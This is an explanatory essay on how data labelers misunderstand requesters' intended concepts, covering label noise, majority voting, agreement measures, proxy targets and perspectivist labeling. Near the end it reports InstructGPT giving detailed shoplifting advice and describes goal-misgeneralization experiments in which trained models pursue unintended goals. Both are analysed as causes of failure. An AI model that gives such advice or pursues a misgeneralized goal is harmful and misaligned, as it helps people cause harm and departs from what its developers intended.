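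With random examples, average accuracy was 41.7% on the ambiguous categories and 98.6% on the clear ones. For "fake dog" in the sense of wolves and foxes, it was 42.2% on ambiguous categories. Pradhan and colleagues describe these figures in their text as majority-vote accuracy, the share of images on which the vote of nine workers was right. In the table caption, they describe them as worker accuracy, the share of individual answers that were right. The caption is almost certainly correct for the 41.7%, which is exactly the plain average of the first seven percentages in the "random examples" column above, and those are worker accuracies.

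Most answers were wrong for wolves, toys, robots and statues, so a majority vote would have recorded the wrong label for most or all of those pictures. Most answers were right for cartoons, dog-shaped objects and the miscellaneous pictures. Pradhan and colleagues state that the majority was wrong on the ambiguous examples. This is too broad, but it holds for the kinds of picture on which workers shared an idea of a dog that differed from the requester's.

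The experiment is too small to give reliable rates. All its questions are about dogs, and the percentages for wolves and foxes are consistent with just three images with nine answers each, and those for stuffed toys with a single image. The team deliberately collected unclear pictures, so an ordinary photograph collection would contain far fewer of them. The team also acted as the requester and chose the clarifying examples knowing which categories it would test. This probably makes the improvement larger than it would be for a requester who doesn't know where the misunderstandings are.

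Labelers in different countries also apply labels differently. In *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024) asked professional raters in the United States, India and Canada whether labels such as "bird", "muffin" and "nurse" applied to images. For one drawing, 92% of the American raters accepted the label "bird", while 86% of the Indian raters said they were unsure. For another, the Americans tended to accept the label, the Canadians tended to reject it and the Indian raters were all unsure. Only a handful of raters from each country saw each drawing, so these answers may not be typical of their countries. Across the whole study, raters' country explained a small but statistically significant part of the variation in their answers.

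### The form of the question changes the answer

The images in Parrish and colleagues' study came from CATS4ML, a public competition to find pictures that image-recognition software mislabels. Ten participants submitted 10,668 unique image-label pairs. The researchers then asked raters the same question in two ways.

In the first task, 19 raters per pair looked at the image and said whether the label applied. For the label "bird", they could choose "Bird", "Not Bird" or "Unable to tell". In the second task, 14 other raters saw the image together with a machine's answer and said whether the machine was right. To compare the tasks, the researchers converted these judgments into answers about the label, so a rater who said the machine's "no" was wrong counted as answering "yes". They counted a pair as "yes" or "no" if at least 66% of the raters agreed on that answer, and as ambiguous otherwise.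 The second task covered about 8,300 of the pairs, with the following results.

| Does the label apply? | Second task: yes | Second task: no | Second task: ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task: yes | 2,714 | 6 | 464 |
| First task: no | 9 | 845 | 614 |
| First task: ambiguous | 1,561 | 325 | 1,787 |

The result changed for 35.8% of the pairs, but only 15 pairs switched between "yes" and "no". The other changed pairs moved into or out of the ambiguous group, sometimes because of a modest change in the votes. For one image labeled "chopsticks", the share of "yes" answers fell from 84% to 64%, just below the threshold.

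*Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023), an earlier account of the same study, gives examples of larger changes. When raters were asked whether a picture of a flycatcher was a bird, 32% said yes and 63% were unable to tell. When other raters were told that a machine had answered "no", 93% said the machine was wrong. For an image labeled "canoe", raters' answers moved toward the machine's. Only 16% saw a canoe when asked directly, but 71% agreed with a machine that had answered "yes".

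The 35.8% cannot all be attributed to the wording of the question, because the two tasks also had different raters, and the second had none from Canada. Many pairs were included in the second task because raters had disagreed about them in the first, and raters would have agreed on some of those in any repetition. The study did not repeat the first task with new raters, which would have shown how many labels change when the question stays the same.

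These other causes don't easily explain why so many of the changes went in one direction. More than half of the pairs that changed went from ambiguous to "yes", and the total number of "yes" results rose from 3,184 to 4,284, while the number of "no" results fell. The guidelines for the second task are a possible reason. They listed reasons why a machine might be wrong, including "Artistic depiction of the label" and "Unexpected or atypical depiction of the label". The researchers wrote the list to classify the machine's mistakes, but raters may also have used it to interpret the labels, because it implies that a painted bird counts as a bird. Raters in the first task had no such guidance.

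The answer options also affect what the labels record. In the first task, "unable to tell" was the most common answer for 2,039 pairs. Some of these images lacked the necessary information, such as those of people in white coats who might or might not be physicians. Others were clear, but the concept was ambiguous. Raters disagreed or were unsure about whether "bird" applied to a painting of a bird, a sports team's bird mascot and a whole roast chicken. Parrish and colleagues note that many labeling tasks offer only "yes" and "no", and expect that raters would split on such images if they had to choose. The carmaker's question about dogs also offers only those two answers, so the labels don't show whether a labeler hesitated over a statue or was certain.

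## Why a shared misunderstanding is not random label noise

Eight percent of the labels in the carmaker's collection are wrong by its own rule. If the labelers had made these errors at random, a model trained on enough photographs could still have learned that rule. But all the errors are on toys and statues, and everyone who reads the question as these labelers did repeats them.

### Where the errors fall

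Label noise means recorded labels that differ from the right ones. Researchers classify it by what affects the chance of an error, and Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, describe three models. Under random noise, which they call symmetric, the chance of an error is the same for every input. For example, a labeler's finger might slip on one photograph in twenty, whatever it shows. Under class-dependent noise, the chance depends only on the right label. Hurried labelers might miss a tenth of all dogs but rarely report one that isn't there. Under input-dependent noise, the chance also depends on the input itself, so labelers may mislabel a dog photographed at dusk more often than one photographed at noon.

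A transition matrix can express all three. Its entry Tᵢⱼ(x) is the chance that input x receives label j when the right label is i. For K classes, K² constants fully describe class-dependent noise. Input-dependent noise takes K² functions of the input, and *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) points out that this makes the problem far harder.

A misunderstood task is an extreme case of input-dependent noise. When the right answer is "no dog", the carmaker's labelers record "dog" with probability 1 for toys and statues and probability 0 for everything else, including parking lots and cats.

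Suppose class-dependent noise had produced the same number of errors. The right answer is "no dog" for 68% of the photographs, so labelers would have to mark 11.8% of these (8 out of every 68) "dog", whether they show a toy or a parking lot. The right label would still be the more common one for each kind of photograph, so a model that learned the more common labels would follow the carmaker's rule perfectly, even though 8% of its training labels were wrong. After the misunderstanding, the more common label for toys is "dog", so a model that learned this way would be wrong on 8% of photographs.

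A learner can ignore symmetric noise and still arrive at the right rule, which Zhu and colleagues call immunity. This requires plenty of data and no more wrong labels than right ones. Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023) note in *AQuA* that large neural networks can fit even randomly assigned labels perfectly, so a network with few examples may memorize individual labeling errors. For language data, Reidsma and Carletta write in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* that machine learning tolerates disagreement that looks like random noise. But a model learns patterned disagreement as if it were real, which makes its scores look better than they should.

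Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) devised a statistical test in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* and concluded that noise in real-world data is unlikely to depend on the class alone. Misunderstanding the task is only one possible cause, since labelers also make more errors on blurry photographs than on sharp ones. The important difference between these causes is whether the right label remains the most common one.

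Zhu and colleagues measure this with what they call relative signal strength. For a yes-or-no question, let η be the probability that the right label for an input is "dog", and η̃ the probability that the recorded label is "dog". The relative signal strength is

(η̃ − ½) / (η − ½),

or zero if the fraction is negative. For a blurry terrier that 80% of labelers recognize, it is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, compared with 1 for a label without noise. For a toy that 70% of labelers call a dog, the fraction is (0.7 − 0.5)/(0 − 0.5) = −0.4, so the signal strength is zero. More photographs can make up for a weak signal, but not for a signal of zero.

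### What a majority vote does

Requesters often ask several labelers about each photograph and keep the majority's answer, which is the simplest form of aggregation. Suppose 2N + 1 labelers answer independently and each is right with probability p. Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010), in *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers*, give the probability q that the majority is right:

q = Σ C(2N+1, i) · p^(2N+1−i) · (1 − p)^i, summed over i = 0, 1, …, N

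Here i is the number of wrong answers, and C(2N+1, i) is the number of ways to choose the labelers who give them. With nine labelers, N is 4, so the sum covers outcomes with zero to four wrong answers.

| Number of labelers | Majority right if each is right 80% of the time | Majority right if each is right 42% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 42% |
| 3 | 90% | 38% |
| 9 | 98% | 31% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 21% |
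| 101 | almost 100% | 5% |

Each additional pair of labelers makes the majority vote more reliable if labelers are right more than 50% of the time and less reliable if they are right less often than that, because adding votes makes the more common answer more likely to win.

The formula assumes that a labeler is equally accurate on every item, so entering an average accuracy can give a misleading result. Suppose labelers are right 80% of the time on half of the photographs and 4% of the time on the other half. Their average accuracy is 42%, but a majority vote of nine labelers is right on 49% of the photographs, because it is right on almost all of the first half and almost none of the second. The dog experiment had a similar mixture, with majorities wrong on wolves and statues but not on cartoons.

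Average accuracy can also make a shared misunderstanding look harmless. The carmaker's labelers are right on 92% of photographs, but they all mislabel the same 8%, so a majority vote is wrong on 800 photographs in 10,000. If nine labelers each had an independent 92% chance of being right on every photograph, a majority vote would be wrong on only about 3 in 10,000.

Systematic errors are less of a problem when labelers don't share them. Pradhan and colleagues give the example of a teenager who rates movies too leniently and a protective parent who rates them too strictly. A requester can detect such habits and correct for them, or hope that they cancel out in the vote. But all the labelers on a project usually read the same instructions, so they all lack the same information if the instructions leave something out.

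### Agreement is not validity

Requesters without an answer key often judge labels by agreement, which is how often different labelers give the same item the same label. But they also need validity, which means that the labels capture the intended concept. Careless mistakes reduce validity, and they also reduce agreement because labelers who make them independently seldom do so on the same item. Agreement is therefore a reasonable check for carelessness, but not for a shared misunderstanding, which reduces validity and can leave agreement as high as before.

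A common measure of agreement is κ (kappa), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Reidsma and Carletta report that computational linguists widely take 0.8 as a guarantee that data are fit for use and regard 0.67 to 0.8 as tolerable. The carmaker's labelers reach 1 because they all follow the same rule.

Even a comparison with the carmaker's own answers would pass this test. The carmaker and its labelers agree on 92% of photographs. If each side assigned labels at random in its current proportions, they would agree on 0.40 × 0.32 + 0.60 × 0.68 = 53.6%. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.536)/(1 − 0.536) = 0.83, although the two sides disagree about every toy and statue.

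Asking the same labelers again doesn't expose the problem either. *Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes a grid that combines agreement between labelers with each labeler's consistency over time. The result is "good quality" when both are high, and "systematic errors" when labelers agree with one another but not with their own earlier answers. Labelers who share a firm belief that toys count as dogs would fall under "good quality".

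Software that looks for label errors can also miss a shared misunderstanding. In *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) reason that when many similar examples share a label, that label is correct and any exception is a mistake. If the carmaker added eight correctly labeled toys to its collection, a program built on this reasoning might flag them as errors.

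### Why the labels cannot reveal the intention

Suppose a picture library commissions labels for the same photographs as the carmaker, using the same question. The library's customers search for anything that looks like a dog, so its intended concept is exactly the rule that the carmaker's labelers apply.

1. The labelers see the photographs and the instructions but know nothing else about the requester. Their labels depend on what they see and on their own habits.
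2. Both companies send the same photographs and instructions, so apart from chance they receive the same labels. This remains true however many photographs they send and however many labelers they hire.
3. A method that uses only the photographs and labels has the same material to work with in both cases. It therefore produces the same model for both companies, again apart from chance.
4. The carmaker needs the answer "no dog" for a toy, and the picture library needs "dog".

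Whatever the model answers for a toy or statue, it is wrong for one of the two companies. Its error rates for the two companies therefore add up to at least 8%, so at least one of them is 4% or more. A method could keep both at 4% by tossing a coin for each toy and statue, but it would have to identify the photographs on which the companies disagree.

Zhu and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose there are K classes and a requester can count on a certain minimum signal strength for all but a share ε of the inputs. Then no learning method can guarantee an expected error less than ε(K − 1)/K above the best achievable, however large the training set. For a yes-or-no question with ε = 8%, that gap is 4 percentage points. Ordinary training that ignores the noise stays within 8 points of the best achievable error, plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. These are worst-case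 limits, and a method whose built-in assumptions happen to suit the requester can do better. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, likewise conclude that learning from noisy examples is impossible without some clean examples or strong assumptions about the data.

A method that recovers the right labels from noisy ones can still reproduce a shared misunderstanding. According to *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023), such recovery is possible if each item has at least 2C − 1 labels, where C is the number of classes, so a yes-or-no question needs only three. The method assumes that each item belongs to a hidden class and that its recorded labels are noisy signs of that class, then estimates the hidden classes that best explain the labels. If every labeler calls both terriers and toy terriers dogs, the simplest explanation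 puts them in the same hidden class, so the method recovers the applied concept.

Other methods add assumptions about the noise. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, assume that similar inputs are about equally likely to be mislabeled, because people tend to put things that look alike in the same class. This is realistic for toys, but it holds about equally well whether the toys' labels are all wrong, as they are for the carmaker, or all right, as they are for the picture library. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) notes that assumptions about how right labels turn into recorded ones are hard to verify from noisy data alone.

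### How far other evidence helps

The argument applies only to methods that use just the photographs and labels. In practice, other sources of information are available, including knowledge of the client, the written instructions and models trained on other data.

Someone who knows that the client makes cars can guess that it doesn't want toys. That guess is enough to distinguish the carmaker's task from the picture library's, but it helps little with cases the carmaker hasn't decided, such as the statue that fell off a truck. General knowledge can also mislead labelers, as it probably did the workers in the dog experiment who rejected wolves.

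The written instructions can help reveal the misunderstanding if they cover the case. If they include the words "living animals only" and thousands of toys are labeled "dog", anyone who compares the two can see that the labelers misread the task. A related example may also be enough. In the dog experiment, the example of a robot dog was enough for stuffed toys. But the carmaker's question doesn't mention imitations, so the labels don't contradict it.

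A pretrained model has learned from a large body of other material, so it may reflect what people usually mean by "dog". Zhu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features from a model that had learned from unlabeled images, and achieved state-of-the-art results on CIFAR-N, a set of small pictures with human labeling errors. Such features may make it easier to recognize toys as a group, but whether that group counts as "dog" still depends on the labels.

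Pretrained language models can also look for errors directly. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, found that GPT-4 was better than other automatic methods at detecting label errors in a language task, but worse than people. They counted a label as an error if the labelers who had chosen it later rejected their own reasons for it. The result therefore concerns mistakes that labelers can recognize, not misunderstandings they are unaware of. A model that reflects common usage can help find labelers who depart from it. But if the labelers follow common usage and the requester doesn't, the model will probably give the same answers as the labelers.

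### Labelers who stand by their answers

Labelers who don't know they have misread a task should stand by their answers when they review them. Data from Weber-Genzel and colleagues allow a partial check. Four labelers did natural language inference, which means deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. They labeled 500 sentence pairs on which earlier labelers had disagreed. They could choose several labels for a pair and explained each choice in a sentence. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, which were anonymous, made sense for its label. They upheld 88.6% of their own explanations.

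In one pair, the first sentence states that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two labelers chose "neither" because the text gives no maximum price, and all four labelers later accepted their reasons. A third labeler chose "contradicts" but later rejected that answer, although two of the others accepted it.

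Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used these data to test a model adapted from psychology and survey research, which treats labeling as measurement with error:

Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Y is the label that labeler i gives item j on occasion t, and μⱼ is the true label. Error comes from the item's difficulty (βⱼ), the labeler's lasting tendencies (ρᵢ), and passing influences such as fatigue (σᵢⱼₜ). A second version adds a term δᵢⱼ to μⱼ for the labeler's own stable interpretation of the item, so each labeler can have a personal "true" label. Since labels aren't numbers, Chew and colleagues use the equation as a guide and estimate how various factors change the odds of an error.

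They define errors in two ways. By the common standard, a label is an error if it differs from the label with the most approving judgments for that item. By the labelers' own standard, a label is an error if the person who gave it later rejected the explanation for it. An item is ambiguous if judges accepted explanations for more than one label. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the model's estimates for a typical labeler and otherwise average items.

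| Standard | Odds ratio, ambiguous against other items (95% interval) | Chance of error, other items | Chance of error, ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9.05 (7.31 to 11.20) | about 6% | about 35% |
| Labelers' own | 0.68 (0.50 to 0.92) | about 8% | about 6% |

In the study by Chew and colleagues, ambiguous items had roughly nine times the odds of being mislabeled and about six times the probability, although they describe these items as roughly nine times more likely to be mislabeled. But errors were slightly less common on ambiguous items when judged by the labelers' own standard.

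We would expect this combination from labelers who follow a different rule without realizing it. Someone whose finger slipped will probably notice the mistake on review, but someone who thinks toy dogs count as dogs will look at the toy again and give the same answer, which is wrong by the common standard but correct by their own.

However, part of the pattern follows from the definitions. If a labeler upholds an answer that differs from the common standard, the item counts as ambiguous, because judges have then accepted two labels. Nobody upheld such an answer on the other items. This raises the odds ratio for the common standard and lowers the one for the labelers' own standards. The scoring strengthens the effect because each label enters the common-standard analysis twice, and the second time, a label that differs from the standard counts as correct if the labeler who gave it later rejected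 it. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that their ambiguity measure comes from the labelers' judgments, and they treat it as descriptive rather than causal.

The sentences may also have more than one valid reading, in which case nobody misread them. Chew and colleagues favor this explanation. They looked for evidence in who accepted whose answers. They say large differences between labelers, or between labeler-judge pairs, would suggest individual interpretations. The variance was 0.02 for labelers and 0.23 for pairs, but 0.94 for items and 1.16 for judges, so their conclusion depends largely on how strict the four judges were. They also caution that two labelers may agree because they share a shortcut or learned from the same guidelines. Some labelers may have remembered their own answers and been reluctant to reject them.

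The common standard comes from the same four people, so it can differ from what a requester intended. If all four had misread the task the same way, they could have chosen the same labels, accepted one another's explanations and upheld their own. Neither analysis would then have counted those labels as errors.

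## Telling a misunderstood task from other causes of wrong behavior

Suppose the carmaker's model classifies a stuffed toy on a sidewalk as a dog. The labelers may have misunderstood the task, been careless, or disagreed with the carmaker's rule. The carmaker may also have asked for the wrong thing, or the model may have learned a wrong rule from correct labels. The carmaker needs to know the cause to choose a fix, because new labelers could misread the same unclear instructions, while careless labelers would still make mistakes with clearer ones.

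### Slips and objections

A careless labeler knows the rule but gives an answer that breaks it. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers with experience of labeling projects. The interviewees mostly described such errors as honest mistakes, caused by fatigue or by shortcuts such as judging the mood of a text from a few keywords.

A careless labeler will usually correct a slip on a second look, while one who misunderstood the task won't. A labeler who takes the same shortcut twice will also repeat the mistake, so it helps to ask why they chose the label. "I only saw the ears" points to haste, and "it's a toy dog, and you asked about dogs" points to a misunderstanding. Few projects ask labelers to repeat any of their work. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in an archive of language research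 reported how consistent labelers were with themselves.

Suppose a social media company allows harsh insults against politicians, but a labeler marks one as hateful. To find out whether the labeler misunderstood the policy or objects to it, the company can ask which label the policy requires and which label they would choose if it were up to them. A labeler who misunderstood the policy gets the first question wrong, while one who objects to it gets the first right and gives a different answer to the second. Asking the labeler to label the post again doesn't separate the two cases, because either labeler would repeat the same label.

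This works only if labelers answer honestly, and those who fear losing pay may not admit that they ignored the policy. Some may not know that their own views affect their answers. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which instructions aimed at racial bias in hate speech labels reduced but did not remove it.

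### When the requester asks for the wrong thing

A requester can also get exactly what it asked for and find that it serves the purpose badly. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 study by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, describes the best-known case. American health systems used software to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The software was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year.

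Sick people cost more to treat on average, and insurance claims record costs precisely. But health systems spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Because the software used cost to estimate need, it underestimated the needs of Black patients, although race was not among its inputs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap in spending, including obstacles such as transport and work, and differences in how doctors and patients interact.

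The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the program.

| Patients with the same risk score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost the next year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost the next year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Average number of chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

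Costs were about equal for patients with equal scores, so the software did what its developers had trained it to do. To estimate the effect on patients, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model probably could not match this, because the simulation used illnesses from the year the score was meant to predict. For a more realistic comparison, the researchers trained new models on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

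A requester can tell a badly chosen target from a misunderstanding by asking whether it would be satisfied with a model that reproduced flawless labels. The carmaker would be satisfied if every photograph were labeled according to its rule. The health software already had accurate cost figures, but even a perfect prediction of costs would have underrated Black patients' needs, so the remedy was to change the target. The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. With a new label that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

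Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, use the term "conceptual overfitting" for making a complex idea fit convenient data that represent it poorly. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* calls the cost label a proxy failure, as distinct from a failure in producing labels. It also claims that conventional validity checks would have cleared the software. This is plausible for a check on all patients together, since costs and health needs are highly correlated. But Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem with a fairly ordinary check, comparing scores with recorded illnesses separately for Black and White patients.

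### When the labels are right and the model is wrong

Now suppose that all the carmaker's labels follow its rule, but every living dog in the collection wears a collar and nothing else does. A model could get a perfect test score by looking for collars, but it would then label a stuffed toy wearing a collar as a dog. Researchers call this shortcut learning, where a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right label in the training data but is not part of the concept.

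The carmaker can check how the labelers marked toys in the training data. If they marked them "dog", the model learned the error from the labels. If they marked them "no dog", or if the data contains no toys, the error comes from how the model generalizes.

Correct labels can fail to determine a model's behavior in other ways too. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, define underspecification as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those the training procedure enforces. Many models may fit the same labels equally well, and arbitrary details of training then determine which one the developers get.

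Their team trained fifty image classifiers on the same data with the same procedure, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting settings and the order of the examples. All fifty did about equally well on the standard test. On pictures with added flaws such as motion blur, their results varied far more, on some tests by orders of magnitude. The seed also affected how well medical models handled eye photographs from a new type of camera, and skin conditions on different types of skin.

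Retraining with new random seeds can therefore help diagnose the cause. If the carmaker's collection contains thousands of toys labeled "dog", fifty models trained on it will almost certainly all classify toys as dogs. If it contains no toys, the fifty may classify them differently, which would suggest that the labels don't determine whether a toy counts as a dog. Agreement among the models is harder to interpret, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

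In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) study models that remain competent in a new situation but behave as if they had the wrong goal, even though the training feedback was correct. In one experiment, they gave a language model ten worked examples of evaluating expressions with two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, where the model was supposed to ask for the unknown values before answering. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it responded, "What's 6?" The examples contained no mistakes, but they fitted both the intended rule and the rule "always ask something first".

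In another experiment, a program moves around a grid, gaining a point for each apple it collects and losing one when a monster hits it. It can pick up shields for protection, but they earn no points. Shah and colleagues trained the program in games of 25 steps, where monsters were almost always present, and then tested it in games of 200 steps. By the later stages it had often destroyed every monster, yet it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. A program trained in games of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost the same as one trained in games of 200 steps.

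More varied training situations solved the problem because the scoring was right in all of them. The carmaker could likewise collect a wider range of toys and send them to the same labelers. If the labelers understand the task, the new labels should correct the model. If they have misunderstood it, they will label the new toys "dog" too, and the error will remain.

Shah and colleagues distinguish between what designers want, the blueprint they train the model on, and the behavior that results. They treat goal misgeneralization as a mismatch between the blueprint and the behavior. A misunderstood task and the health software's cost label are both mismatches between what designers want and the blueprint, so this scheme doesn't tell them apart.

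### Advice on stealing from a grocery store

Some failures are hard to assign to a single cause. OpenAI wanted its language model InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, and trained it on people's preferences between answers. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the model gave detailed advice.

Shah and colleagues list this as a possible case of goal misgeneralization. They speculate that training included few harmful questions. On harmless ones, "give an informative answer" earns the same approval as "give an informative answer unless the question is harmful", so the model could have learned either rule. However, OpenAI had told the labelers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness during training. The labelers may therefore have preferred answers like this one, in which case the model learned what they rewarded. One of InstructGPT's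 developers privately told Shah and colleagues that the labelers were probably split, and Shah and colleagues consider the question open.

If the labelers did prefer such answers, their instructions allow two explanations. OpenAI may have wanted helpfulness to come first even for questions about theft, in which case it chose a bad target. Or it may have meant the priority only for ordinary questions, and the labelers misunderstood and applied it more widely. The labelers' rankings of answers to harmful questions would show what the training encouraged, but only OpenAI could explain what its instruction was supposed to cover. More than one cause may have contributed. If labelers saw few harmful questions and disagreed about how to rank the answers, the model would have had to rely mostly on what it learned from harmless ones.

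### Five sources of labeling problems

Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications from 1972 to 2026, in addition to their ten interviews, to work out how labeling goes wrong. They distinguish five sources of problems. The examples in the table apply their definitions to the carmaker.

| Source | Definition | Example | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The labeler did not follow the instructions | A tired labeler marks an empty road "dog" | Retrain labelers, give them feedback or exclude some |
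| Ambiguity | The instructions contain too little information to determine the label | The question does not mention toys | Improve the instructions or the categories |
| Impossibility | The data contain too little information to determine the label | A dark shape could be a dog or a trash bag | Process the data differently or remove items |
| Subjectivity | The label depends on implicit values, beliefs, opinions or assumptions | The question is whether a dog looks dangerous | Improve the instructions or the categories |
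| Identity | The labeler does not belong to the desired group | An AI system answers a survey meant for drivers | Exclude some labelers |

By these definitions, a misunderstood task is usually a case of ambiguity, because the instructions didn't specify something the requester had in mind. It could also count as subjectivity, since the labelers assumed, without saying so, that toys count as dogs, but the suggested remedies are the same for both. If the instructions exclude toys and the labelers misread that sentence, the misunderstanding counts as error, even if they all made the same mistake.

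None of the five definitions covers instructions that are clear but wrong. Suppose a supplier misunderstands the carmaker and writes "include toys". The labelers follow this instruction, but their labels break the carmaker's rule. Harvey and colleagues treat this problem separately, under the question of whether labels fully capture the concept they are meant to measure.

A wrong diagnosis can hurt labelers. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which project managers treated widespread disagreement as a sign of careless work and refused to pay many labelers. If unclear instructions caused the disagreement, withholding pay was unfair and did not fix the instructions.

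Harvey and colleagues recommend letting labelers report that an item can't be labeled, which helps separate impossibility from ambiguity. To separate ambiguity from subjectivity, they suggest having people label the same items twice, presumably because opinions stay fairly stable, while someone who has to guess what the instructions mean may guess differently the next time. But the carmaker's labelers have a settled reading of the question and will repeat their answers, so this check works best when labelers recognize that the instructions are unclear. The scheme may also miss problems that commercial labelers would raise, since all ten interviewees were researchers based in North America.

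### Is there one concept to convey?

So far, the requester's rule has determined which labels are right. Researchers who call themselves perspectivists object to this for subjective questions. They think people can hold different and equally valid beliefs about whether a post is hateful, so disagreement between labelers is information about those beliefs and should stay in the data.

Röttger and colleagues summarize findings that support this position. Non-Black labelers are more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and people who identify as LGBTQ+ are more likely to rate random social media comments as toxic. A majority vote hides such differences and may discard the views of a minority, possibly the people a post attacks. Perspectivists therefore keep each labeler's answer and train models to predict individual answers or the whole range of them. In one study of abuse detection,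 models that learned from separate labelers were better than ordinary models even at predicting a single combined label. A perspectivist might add that requesters sometimes say labelers misunderstood the task when the labelers only hold a different belief.

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang make a different objection in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*. They consider most research on biased labels too narrow because it looks for the cause in labelers' personal opinions and ignores the people who give the orders. They did fieldwork at annotation companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia that hire people from poor and vulnerable groups, and conducted 24 interviews with annotators, managers and computer vision practitioners.

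They borrow the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's concept of symbolic power, the authority to impose meanings that then seem legitimate and natural. They argue that clients impose arbitrary categories on annotators, and through them on the data, while the people involved largely treat this as a technical matter. The categories are arbitrary in that they come from the interests and values of those in charge, not from any natural principle.

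The dog example supports part of this argument, because nothing in nature determines whether a toy should count as a dog for the carmaker. But the argument only works if clients have intended concepts, since they could hardly impose categories they didn't have. The dispute is over whether the client should decide the categories and whether anyone should treat the result as neutral fact. Few people would mind if a carmaker decides which animals its cars should detect. There is more reason to object when a client's categories sort people and affect their chances in life, which is what concerns Miceli, Schuessler and Yang.

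The researchers chose companies with clear hierarchies because they expected decisions there to be easier to trace, so clients may have less control at other companies. In the dog experiment, for example, some crowd workers received a single question and had to decide the rest for themselves.

### Recording opinions or applying a rule

Röttger and colleagues reply that whether a task has one intended concept depends on what the labels are for. In descriptive labeling, the requester wants to record what labelers believe, as in a survey. In prescriptive labeling, the requester wants labelers to apply one belief set out in the guidelines. A researcher who studies attitudes to hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive ones. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) adopts the distinction and also treats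 content moderation as prescriptive. Röttger and colleagues don't consider either approach superior, but they warn that if the requester doesn't choose one, the labels would neither give a clear picture of people's beliefs nor follow one rule consistently.

To test the difference, they randomly divided 60 labelers into three groups of 20. Each group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labelers.

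| Group | Question | Further guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group had the same problem as the carmaker's labelers. Its question referred to criteria, but the labelers had only a short definition to go on. They agreed with each other about as little as the people who gave their personal feelings, and the posts that caused disagreement did not differ systematically between the two groups. Röttger and colleagues conclude that labelers with little guidance tend to fall back on their own views. The detailed guidelines clearly made labels more uniform, but it is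 less certain that they made them correct, because the experiment measured agreement and not validity.

The idea of miscommunication applies fully to prescriptive labeling, where a label is wrong if it breaks the requester's rule, whatever the labeler thinks of that rule. When the guidelines leave out a case, labelers can misunderstand the requester's intent only if the requester has already decided how to label that case.

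Röttger and colleagues argue that written guidelines let people see, review and challenge the chosen belief. This would partly address the concern about imposed categories, but only if outsiders can read the guidelines. In 2021, a whistleblower leaked the 300 pages of guidelines that Facebook's moderators used.

In descriptive labeling, the requester can't overrule a labeler who reports finding a post hateful. But labelers can still misunderstand the question and report what the law forbids or what most people would think, when the intended concept is how they themselves feel about the post. These misunderstandings are harder to spot because the requester expects labelers to disagree. Röttger and colleagues note that an unusual answer may reflect a real difference in beliefs or a mistake. Asking labelers how they understood the question could help tell which.

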